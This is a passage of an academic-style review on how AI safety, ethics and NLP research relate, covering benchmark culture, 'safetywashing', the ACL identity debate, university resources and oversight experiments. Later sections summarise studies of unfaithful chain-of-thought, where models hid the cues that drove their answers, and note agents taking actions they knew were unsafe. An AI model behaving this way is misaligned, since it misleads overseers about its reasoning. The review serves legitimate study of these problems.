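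A single paper on jailbreaks that mentions disinformation could put someone in the mixed group, so it is hard to know how many mixed authors really connect the two fields. Some of the other evidence for a split is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller interpret as dependence on a few brokers, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random. Chains of at most five collaborations linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance, but they linked only 15% of pairs within ethics.

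Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as bridging the divide. Most papers on any subject do not discuss neighboring fields, so "disengaged" need not mean a refusal to talk. The bridging papers were more often about whose values a system should have than about engineering. About 31% of them dealt with moral reasoning, against 10% of the disengaged papers, and none dealt with resistance to attacks and similar robustness problems, against 20% of the disengaged papers.

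Alignment and ethics researchers are divided partly by their methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies with people less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The team recruited mainly through a conference intended to bring the two sides together, so the gap is probably larger in the wider field. In the hospital, a technical researcher with this attitude would run a thousand test questions without talking to any AAL speakers.

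AI safety research covers more than the extinction risks it is known for. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed references from 11 influential papers, and selected 383 papers from 2,783 candidates. They sorted these by eight types of risk. The largest group was about coping with noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers directly addressed human extinction. They argue that equating safety with preventing extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

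Some of this breadth comes from their method. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so a paper on helping the shop's email classifier cope with typing errors could have qualified if its authors presented it as safety work. They ran the search in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. The review shows that many people work on safety without that motive, but it doesn't show how common the motive is among safety researchers today.

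### Whether AI safety should include ethics

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so a study of dialect bias qualifies as fully as a study of deception. They reject limiting the field to catastrophes, which would exclude much of the technical work on today's systems, or to the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power. They also point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the training text. They want AI companies to stop running separate ethics and safety teams, and conferences to publish both kinds of work.

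A broad definition raises the worry that work on catastrophes would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not prevent the most. This is fair in principle, but it assumes that funders can compare how much harm each kind of work prevents. They may favour work whose benefits they can count, such as helping the hospital's eight patients, over a study of deception that might save a number of people nobody can count. A broad definition would be safer if funders reserved some money for risks that are hard to measure.

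There is also a case for keeping the fields apart, because much of ethics is not about reducing harm. A patient may deserve to know why the chatbot dismissed her results even if the explanation prevents no future mistake. Whether a software company should have so much influence over how a hospital treats its patients is a question about legitimate power. Such questions would be easy to neglect if ethics became a branch of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that these questions fall outside safety, but reply that a project can belong to more than one field. Their definition would group work on reducing harm under safety and leave the rest of ethics outside it.

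Another reason for separation, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention, is that independent communities can pursue different ideas without diluting them in a forced synthesis. An expert on AAL shouldn't have to learn how to inspect a neural network. But separation means that neither field covers problems like the abuse filter. Shared tests would catch many of these problems without a merger, and Roytburg and Miller suggest one that would require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time. Demands for "justice" are sometimes too vague to build into a system, as some engineers object, but the difference between 2% and 6% is as precise as anything in safety research.

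Critics of safety work, including Bird, often suspect that it protects companies from regulation. A company can point to its research on future catastrophes as proof that it acts responsibly while it lobbies against rules for the products it sells now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this "safety-washing" and count it as a reason not to limit the field to catastrophes. The risk is real, especially when the company employs the researchers and decides what they may publish. But a company can use ethics research in the same way, by advertising a good fairness score while it opposes independent audits.

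Safety researchers do not necessarily oppose regulation either. Of the 38 safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging the divide, 13 discussed public oversight and the knowledge and legal powers it needs, compared with 1 of the 21 bridging papers from ethics. These papers are too few and unusual to show what most safety researchers think. Still, a regulator with the power to switch off the hospital's chatbot would need the ethics researcher's breakdown to notice the 6% and the alignment researcher's tests to find out whether either figure holds when nobody is checking.

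## What the field is for: language, general AI and benchmark scores

An NLP researcher who switches from translation to alignment can keep the same routine of choosing a test set, beating the best earlier score and publishing the result. Whether the switch changes anything depends on what the new test measures and on what NLP is for. Researchers disagree about the field's purpose. Some want better tools, some want to understand language, and some want general AI.

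### In defence of shared tests

NLP adopted shared tests partly to prevent empty claims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the mid-1980s, when Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA promoted the Common Task Framework. Sceptics had accused the field of preferring glamorous theories to performance. Under the framework, everyone trained on the same public data and a referee scored every entry by the same rule. Researchers who had been getting new results twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

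The main benefit of a shared test is comparable claims. Suppose one team reports 90% on its own 300 emails and another reports 80% on a different 300. The second team may have the better program and the harder emails, but nobody can tell until both programs label the same emails. Face recognition had this problem before the US government started a common test in 1993. Few developers had reported results on a shared set of images, so buyers had no informed way to choose between their systems.

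Tests also show where systems fail. Jia and Liang's altered reading test, for example, was more convincing than any argument about whether the systems of the time understood what they read.

Benchmark scores also help outsiders. A student at an unknown university who gets 86% on the shop's emails has beaten the team with 84.6%, whatever reviewers think of the student's department. This advantage shrinks when only the largest models can win, but judging papers without scores is unfair in other ways. Before 2000, according to *Conference Report ACL 2025* (2025), papers in the field often had no evaluation section, and reviewers decided whether the ideas were interesting. That left more room for originality, but it also let reviewers' prejudices have more influence.

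### What authors present as valuable

Critics object more to the tests' central place in the field than to the tests themselves. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined what researchers present as good about their own work. They took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers divided up the papers and read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, covering more than 3,500 sentences. They marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable, so "our method trains twice as fast" would count towards efficiency. They started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them.

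| Value | Papers that appealed to it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Birhane and colleagues also recorded how each paper justified its project. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, 17% named one without explaining how the project related to it, 11% explained the connection somewhat, and 4% explained it rigorously. One paper discussed possible harm and another mentioned it.

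Two people annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87% of their judgments about values in sentences, but their agreement on the values in each paper, corrected for chance, was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another team might therefore get somewhat different percentages, though hardly different enough to close a gap between 96% and zero.

The figure for performance is unsurprising, since it would be odd to propose a method without reporting whether it works. The sample also consists of machine-learning papers rather than NLP papers, and the most-cited ones tend to describe general methods, for which researchers can say little about specific harms. The comparison between benefits and harms is more telling. Of the 100 papers, 32 named a need in society and at most two mentioned any harm. If researchers left out harms because social effects are too hard to predict, as they often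 say, they would have left out benefits too.

Birhane and colleagues then argue that authors define these values in ways that concentrate power, but the percentages cannot establish this. Efficiency, for example, includes low cost and low memory use, which also help people with little money.

### What a general test can measure

Raji and colleagues accept tests of a definite task, such as transcribing speech, but object to treating a test as a measure of general ability. They argue that a test used this way lacks *construct validity*, meaning that it does not measure what people claim it does. Their main example from NLP is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of tests from 2018. Its makers gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. This left a handful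 of tasks in English, most of which involved comparing two sentences. Raji and colleagues compare such collections to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world.

People nevertheless draw large conclusions from the scores. When Microsoft's DeBERTa beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

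Averaging scores across tasks makes matters worse. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but that anyone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more. A program that scores 99% on irises and 80% on mushrooms has the same average as one with the scores reversed, but only the second might be accurate enough to help someone choose mushrooms to eat.

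Benchmark scores also influence which papers get published. *Conference Report ACL 2025* describes a paper that proposed a new way to create training data. Reviewers rejected it mainly because the new method scored only 57% on the task, while two large models scored about 61%. In *I am worried by NLP research culture*, Reiter (2026) complains that researchers still use ROUGE, an obsolete measure of summary quality, because it is standard on leaderboards. These practices persist even though most NLP researchers in a 2022 survey thought benchmarks got too much attention.

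Raji and colleagues are right that no finite test covers all of language, but general scores are less arbitrary than their museum comparison suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and found that a single underlying score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. It would have accounted for far less if the tests had as little in common as the museum's rooms. The tests therefore measure something general about a model, but they don't show how well it will work for the shop's second-language customers. To find that out, Raji and colleagues recommend breaking down the errors by group.

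### Whether alignment research only changes the test

Ren and colleagues used this underlying score to check whether progress on safety tests is separate from progress in general. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its results on the 12 tests, with weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. They ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by each safety test, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

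ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
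|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | Human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
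| Not stereotyping when the evidence is unclear | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests closely track general capability. A developer could raise the scores on those tests just by training a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. Harding and Kirk-Giannini used the word for companies that hide behind safety research while opposing regulation. With only 26 models, chance can easily produce correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction, so the small figures for bias show only that there is no strong link.

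The choice of formula alone can turn a safety test into a capability test. *Calibration* means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose model A gives each answer with 90% confidence and gets 90% right, while model B gives each answer with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But one common measure, the Brier score, adds a term that depends on accuracy, so A gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so B scores worse. Among the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

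People prefer competent answers, so a test of preferences such as MT-Bench rewards competence. An NLP researcher who moves to alignment by trying to raise an MT-Bench score is therefore doing much the same work as before, with a different test. Tests of bias, which most people would call ethics work, were more distinct from capability than tests of alignment with preferences. One exception is the half of BBQ that its makers included only for comparison, which has a correlation of 0.77 with capability and which Google DeepMind has reported as a safety result.

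The finding is less damaging to alignment in Bowman's sense. Bowman helped create GPQA as material for experiments like the one with laypeople and an unreliable medical model. In such experiments, researchers keep the model the same and compare how often its supervisors reach the right answer with and without a procedure. We cannot judge whether the procedure works from the fact that better models score higher on GPQA. Ren and colleagues answer that norms such as keeping the model the same have been weak, because once a measure becomes popular, the easiest way to raise scores on it is to use a better model. This is a good reason to distrust a company that lists GPQA under safety, but not to dismiss the experiment.

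Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory, by which they mean long verbal arguments about future systems, a counterproductive guide to research. Their results partly contradict this. Bowman had argued that training on human ratings could push capable models towards flattery, and Ren and colleagues found that more capable models repeated users' opinions back more often.

A property can still be important when it correlates highly with capability. Patients are better off with a truthful medical chatbot even if it is truthful only because it is more capable.

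### Later evidence on safety tests

Readers soon questioned the method. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum summary of the study, a reader called nostalgebraist noted that the paper relied partly on the "slope" between capability and safety but did not define it in the methods section. The omission matters because a rank correlation cannot show how much safety scores rise with capability. If each more capable model scored only a hundredth of a point higher on safety, the correlation would still be 1.

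Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of agents' behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

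F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This beat five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Another test, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can appear to be holding back when it is actually unable to do the task.

Wang and colleagues also found that correlations from small samples can be misleading. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge seemed to behave worse in AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 when the sample grew to 18 models. More capable models did better at simulated customer service (0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the team enlarged the sample from 21 models to 40, though there is too little data to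 show whether the link really weakened. The correlations from 2024 therefore describe the models of that time, and Ren and colleagues themselves advised repeating the measurements as training methods change.

A test that measures safety separately from capability can still be a poor test. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only already known risks. Most results were simple pass rates, and only 36 of the tests distinguished between more and less serious harms. Without that distinction, a chatbot that insults a user could get the same score as one that helps a user make a poison. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents in several tests recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway, which a test of moral knowledge such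 as ETHICS would not detect.

Moving to alignment changes the focus of research when the researcher studies something that greater capability alone will not fix. Flattery by models and vulnerability to jailbreaks seem to qualify, as do experiments that compare ways of supervising the same model. Researchers have an incentive to obscure this distinction because, as Ren and colleagues note, they can present ordinary work as safety research to win grants.

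### Whether the ACL is an AI conference

The dispute about scores is part of a larger one about what the field should study. In her presidential address to the ACL in Bangkok, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, Bender (2024) said that NLP researchers ask how languages differ, how to build and evaluate tools for transcription or translation, and how language technology interacts with "existing systems of power and oppression", while AI researchers ask how to build machines that think like people or surpass them.

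Bender considers machine learning useful, but she thought that trying to prove a machine intelligent leads to bad science. Researchers misuse benchmarks, reviewers demand comparisons with commercial models that nobody can inspect, and training sets become too large for anyone to be sure they exclude the test questions. Reviewers also dismiss papers that use no large language model, study one language in detail, or make only modest claims. She listed eight papers from that year's meeting that had nothing to do with "AI", including one on speech recognition for Mvskoke, an Indigenous language of the United States.

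The NLP researcher Yoav Goldberg replied the same day in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (Goldberg, 2024). He strongly agreed with Bender's title and with her remark that AI is not the only goal of NLP, but he thought she had attacked a straw man. Her slides attributed to AI "as a research & commercial field" the beliefs that humanity's destiny is to merge with machines and that resistance is futile. Goldberg answered that there are no academic AI conferences by that definition.

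Goldberg also disagreed about what belongs to language. He at first thought that the field's move towards "reasoning" was no longer about language, but changed his mind because people reason in language and have to reason to communicate. He defended comparisons with closed models whenever they bear on an author's claim. In his view, a researcher who says that a task is too hard for current systems has to try the best ones, even if their makers keep the details secret. He also wanted better tools for searching huge training sets.

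Goldberg is right about the straw man, since few people who submit papers to AI conferences expect to merge with a machine. He is also right about closed models in the cases he describes, and Bowman's examples show that leaving out the best systems can lead researchers to underclaim. But neither point refutes Bender's complaint about reviewers. Reiter has seen reviewers mark papers without neural networks as outside the scope of ARR, and doctoral students have told him that they gave up promising methods because such papers were so hard to publish. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the dispute counted how often this happens.

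David Mortensen thought both of them drew the boundaries too narrowly. In ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, he argued that computational linguistics, NLP and machine learning all belong at the ACL. Goldberg had written that the ACL was "in no way or form" a computational linguistics conference. Mortensen, a computational linguist who publishes at the ACL, took this as evidence that Goldberg had overlooked many of its members. He also dismissed "AI" as a marketing term that has covered everything from hand-written grammars to neural networks.

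Mortensen had also encountered the kind of reviewer Bender described. One gave a linguistics paper a very low score because its machine-learning methods were well known, although the paper used them to settle a question about particular languages. But in many such cases, he wrote, a senior reviewer with a broader view had stepped in. He suggested renaming the society the Association for Computing and Language.

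Their disagreement about subject matter does not correspond to a disagreement about ethics. Bender wants a narrower subject and more attention to society. She thinks these go together because people who know a language community will notice when technology harms it. Goldberg wants a broader subject and objects to mixing a campaign against AI companies with the question of what NLP is, though he allows that the campaign may be justified. Mortensen hardly discusses ethics. A researcher could agree with Goldberg that reasoning is part of language and with Bender that the field should study power and oppression.

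### Activism and neutral science

Goldberg's reply ends with the line "Activism leads to bad science". He gives no separate argument for it, but a familiar one is that science works only if people accept results they dislike. Someone who campaigns against a technology has a stake in finding that it fails, as someone who sells it does in finding that it works, and readers who cannot repeat the experiment have reason to distrust both. On this view, researchers should find out what is true and leave citizens and governments to decide what to do about it.

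This is a good argument for neutrality in judging evidence, but not in choosing what to study. An activist and the shop's owner should arrive at the same accuracy for emails from second-language writers. Whether anyone counts those emails separately depends on whose problems the team thinks are worth measuring. A team that reports only the overall score has also made that choice, though it may not have realized it. Medical researchers choose to work on malaria because they want fewer people to die of it, and nobody thinks this makes their trials unreliable.

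Birhane and colleagues list other claims that researchers use to present their work as neutral. One is that social effects lie outside their expertise. This is often true, and is a reason to work with people who have that expertise or leave a question to them, but a researcher who claims a social benefit has already made a claim outside their expertise. Another is that critics should blame whoever deployed a system with bad data. This is sometimes right, but the researcher may have published that data.

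Career pressure, like political commitment, can distort research. Reiter thinks research culture is worse than it was in 1990, because many people now need a certain number of papers to start a doctorate, finish one or get promoted. In 2026 the ACL rejected 100 submissions without review because they cited works that did not exist. To guard against distortion from either source, authors should release their data, report results that go against them, and let opponents repeat the work.

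Goldberg's line would apply to alignment as much as to ethics. Bowman wrote of an obligation to pressure people who can prevent harm, and a researcher who fears a catastrophe has a stake in finding signs of one.

### Resnik's three balances

Two years after Bender's address, Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland opened the ACL's 2026 meeting by arguing that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe". In his own summary, *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he says the commercial success of large language models had upset three balances. Researchers should draw on both earlier knowledge and new methods, but the new methods now dominate. They can study what makes language distinctive and human, or treat language as a way to get information in and out of AI systems, and the second approach has taken over. A research community exists mainly to add to human knowledge, but preparing young members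 for jobs, especially in industry, now overshadows that purpose.

The field has been through revolutions before. In 1996, Resnik co-edited a book about combining older methods, based on rules and symbols, with the statistical methods that had taken over in the previous decade. He thinks the field used to swing back toward older methods after such changes but no longer can, because power is concentrated and everyone has converged on methods that need enormous resources. "We have lost scientific pluralism," he wrote. In his view, the results include a flood of papers that show only that a language model can be used to improve a score, and a peer-review system that can't handle them. If the field does nothing else, it will become one more machine-learning conference. Resnik (2026), in *A New Balancing Act*, repeated the talk in September and described it as a call to action.

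The linguist Mark Liberman called the pendulum metaphor valid but preferred one that he and Ken Church had used in 2021, of grazing herds that migrate with the seasons. In their account, small communities keep working outside the mainstream in every period, and one of them produces the next fashion. Neural network researchers were one such community for years.

The ACL's growth makes it hard to tell who is right. Yue Zhang wrote in a keynote abstract on the ACL (2026) website that the ACL had grown more than 30-fold in two decades, and the meeting received over 12,000 submissions, according to the proceedings of ACL (2026). Suppose that twenty years ago 80 of 400 submissions dealt with language for its own sake. If linguists still sent in 80, their share would have fallen from 20% to under 1% without anyone leaving. "Lost" is therefore too strong, since the ACL still invites papers on phonology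 and people still write them. But Resnik worries about whether a neglected approach can recover, and the students who told Reiter that they had given up theirs are evidence that some cannot. In 2025, the ACL's president suggested going back to separate, smaller conferences, which might protect such work better than appeals to balance.

### Room for alignment and ethics work

Bender's position makes ethics work part of the subject, because studying a language means dealing with the people who speak it. Her position also leaves room for some alignment work, although it seems to place alignment among the questions about thinking machines. Researchers can reject the goal of building such machines and still have reason to study the systems that others build in pursuit of it, just as an opponent of motorways may have good reason to study car crashes. The hospital's chatbot is a language technology,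 and when it misses an urgent blood test, it affects society in the way that she wants the ACL to examine. Her argument excludes only research that depends on much more capable systems, and whether those are coming is a factual question that can't be settled by defining NLP.

Bird, who also wants the ACL to centre on human language, is more hostile to AI safety, comparing it to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which engineers pile guardrails on top of monitoring systems. That is an argument for regulation, but until regulation comes, patients who use a chatbot still benefit when someone fixes its faults.

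Alignment fits easily within the field as Goldberg sees it. If reasoning is part of language, then checking whether a model's written reasoning matches what it actually does is language processing. Ethics work also fits if it meets ordinary scientific standards, as the tests of reward models on African American Language do. Mortensen's pluralism includes both and protects them from reviewers who think only one kind of question is interesting. Neither view obliges anyone to work on alignment or ethics.

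Resnik blames harm to the public on the deployment of systems whose underlying theory nobody understands well, which is a reason to study why models behave as they do. Ed Hovy also called for such research at the ACL's 2025 meeting. He said papers that merely report what a model can do are like popcorn, because they leave the reader empty again after ten minutes. His criticism would also apply to a paper that raises a TruthfulQA score by using a larger model, even if the conference classified it as safety research.

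## Whether university researchers can contribute: resources, results and independence

Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, and university researchers could give this as a reason for leaving alignment alone. Companies own most of the strongest AI models, and a professor with a handful of chips cannot train anything like them or test them before release. Experiments on weaker models may be out of date before they are published, as Bowman found with papers about BERT. If this objection is right, alignment is a job for people in companies, and academics owe the public little more than warnings.

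The objection combines several shortages that can occur separately. For example, anyone with a credit card can query many of the leading models, but an outsider couldn't observe what a company's staff do with an unreleased model on any university budget.

### How far behind universities are

Universities have far less computing power than industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from academia alone. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the main chips for training AI, at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Meanwhile, the computing power used for notable models has been doubling about every five months.

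Research money in the United States is also going to fewer projects. The National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

Yet computing power is only weakly linked to an NLP paper's influence. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected data on the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from the ACL's main conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable figures, the fifth with the most computing power had 84% to 90% of the total computing power each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, they found that ten times the computing power was associated with a citation ranking about 3.5 percentile points higher.

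Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, so the pattern might look different if every paper did. Citations also do not measure whether research makes AI safer, since academics can cite one another's work while companies ignore it. But the figures are evidence against the idea that research on a small budget is not worth doing.

### What researchers can borrow

Governments and companies provide some of the resources that academics lack. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computers, data and models, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Bruch (2026) reported that in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version. The UK government's Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million. The government also announced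 up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon for experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

AI companies also give researchers free credits and accounts, but an award does not always lead to research. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten access schemes in September 2026, six of them run by AI companies. Nine stated who could apply. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven gave no figures on use or results. Lavinda had also won 25 accounts for a scientific team at a US university whose policy required a review of AI tools, even free ones. Lavinda asked for permission and received an automatic ticket, but no substantive reply in the next 18 days. In this single case, the company had provided access but the university had not yet said whether the team could use it.

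Even a generous scheme seldom lets outsiders see how a company made its model. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Researchers can look inside a model if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers it learned in training). Some of these models are strong, but the largest are too big for a laboratory with four GPUs.

The objection is therefore correct about some important work. Academics cannot train the most capable models, and they need a company's permission to test its unreleased models or monitor its own AI agents. Their past work makes it easier to judge whether they can do anything else of value.

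### Debates about science fiction

Bowman's alignment group at New York University started with about a dozen researchers. One problem they took up was how someone can judge an expert's answer without the knowledge to check it. If the expert lies, a second expert who argues the other side might expose the lie.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with hard questions about science fiction stories. Two debaters read the story and defended different answers, only one of which was right, to a judge who had not read it. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either ended the debate or asked for another round. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, whom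 the researchers had assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Each judge tried to maximise a score,

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and gave the right answer 90% scored −0.25. One who continued twice and gave it only 10% scored −3.42. A judge who stopped at once and called it 50–50 would have scored −1. The formula rewards honest estimates and punishes confident mistakes heavily.

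| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Single expert | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Single expert | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

When the debaters were human, debate cut the judges' error rate from 26% to 16%. The judges had seen only 3.5% of the story on average. Human debate was also the only format in which the average judge scored better than someone who answered 50–50 on every question.

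When GPT-4 argued, judges were not clearly more accurate with debates than with a single expert. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. A single human expert who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges did better with debates and worse with single experts when the arguers were people, who were more skilled than GPT-4. If the same happens as models become more skilled, debate will become more useful as supervisors need it more. But people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill, and the difference between debates and single experts with human arguers was only modestly significant (p = 0.04).

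The experiment was cheap and somewhat improvised. Its 19 participants were 12 students from the university's debating team, six members of the research team and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. The researchers added the single-expert format partway through. The result might not hold for questions on which judges already have strong opinions, since nobody has strong opinions about a science fiction story they haven't read.

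*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate between AI systems helps human judges assess claims about COVID-19. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among judges who watched two AI systems debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who talked to one AI system. Debate can therefore help human judges, although GPT-4 had shown no benefit on different tasks in 2023. But judges who are wrong three times in ten do not yet offer much protection against a dangerous system.

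### Reasons that leave out the reason

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor could read it to learn why the model chose its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman tested whether it can be trusted. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a cue that should not have affected the answers. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". In another, the user suggested an answer.

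The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers. Of the 426 explanations the team read that supported the answer the cue suggested, only one mentioned the cue. A hospital chatbot with this fault might agree with a patient's guess that a blood test result is nothing to worry about, then give medical reasons unrelated to why it agreed.

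The problem persists in newer models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later tests of models trained specifically to reason before answering. Some used a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none.

Researchers now disagree about what such tests prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention the hint. This argument has some merit, because any short explanation leaves things out, and a doctor who does not list every influence on a diagnosis is not lying. But a supervisor needs to know if the patient's guess changed the chatbot's answer. And if a model used a hint but writes that it did not see one, its explanation is false, not just incomplete.

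### An exam that models outgrew

To test a method of supervision, researchers need questions that the supervisor cannot answer but somebody else can. David Rein, Bowman and others made GPQA for this purpose in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the subject got 34% right after more than half an hour each with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have given them 25%. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. GPT-4 got 39%.

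*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that models overtook the experts within about a year. By September 2026, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, was 95.45%, and the testing company Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models.

A score this high also weakens GPQA as a test of supervision. If a model gets 95% of the questions right, a supervisor who accepts all its answers also scores 95%, and no procedure can improve on that by much. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using questions on which two models disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes this approach with GPQA and two other tests.

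GPQA became a standard test for the strongest models, so academics produced something the rest of the field used. It was useful for telling the best models apart for only about three years, and anyone who makes such a test should expect to have to replace it.

### Whose preferences count

He He, a computer scientist at New York University, also worked with an Oxford-led team on a question closer to ethics: whose preferences should developers train their models to satisfy? For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each described their background and values, then started up to six conversations on topics of their choice. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because every rating is linked to a profile, researchers can see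 who liked what instead of averaging everyone's ratings.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. When 100 white Americans chose the model instead of a representative 100, average satisfaction among Americans was no lower, so a company that checked only the average would not notice that non-white Americans were less satisfied.

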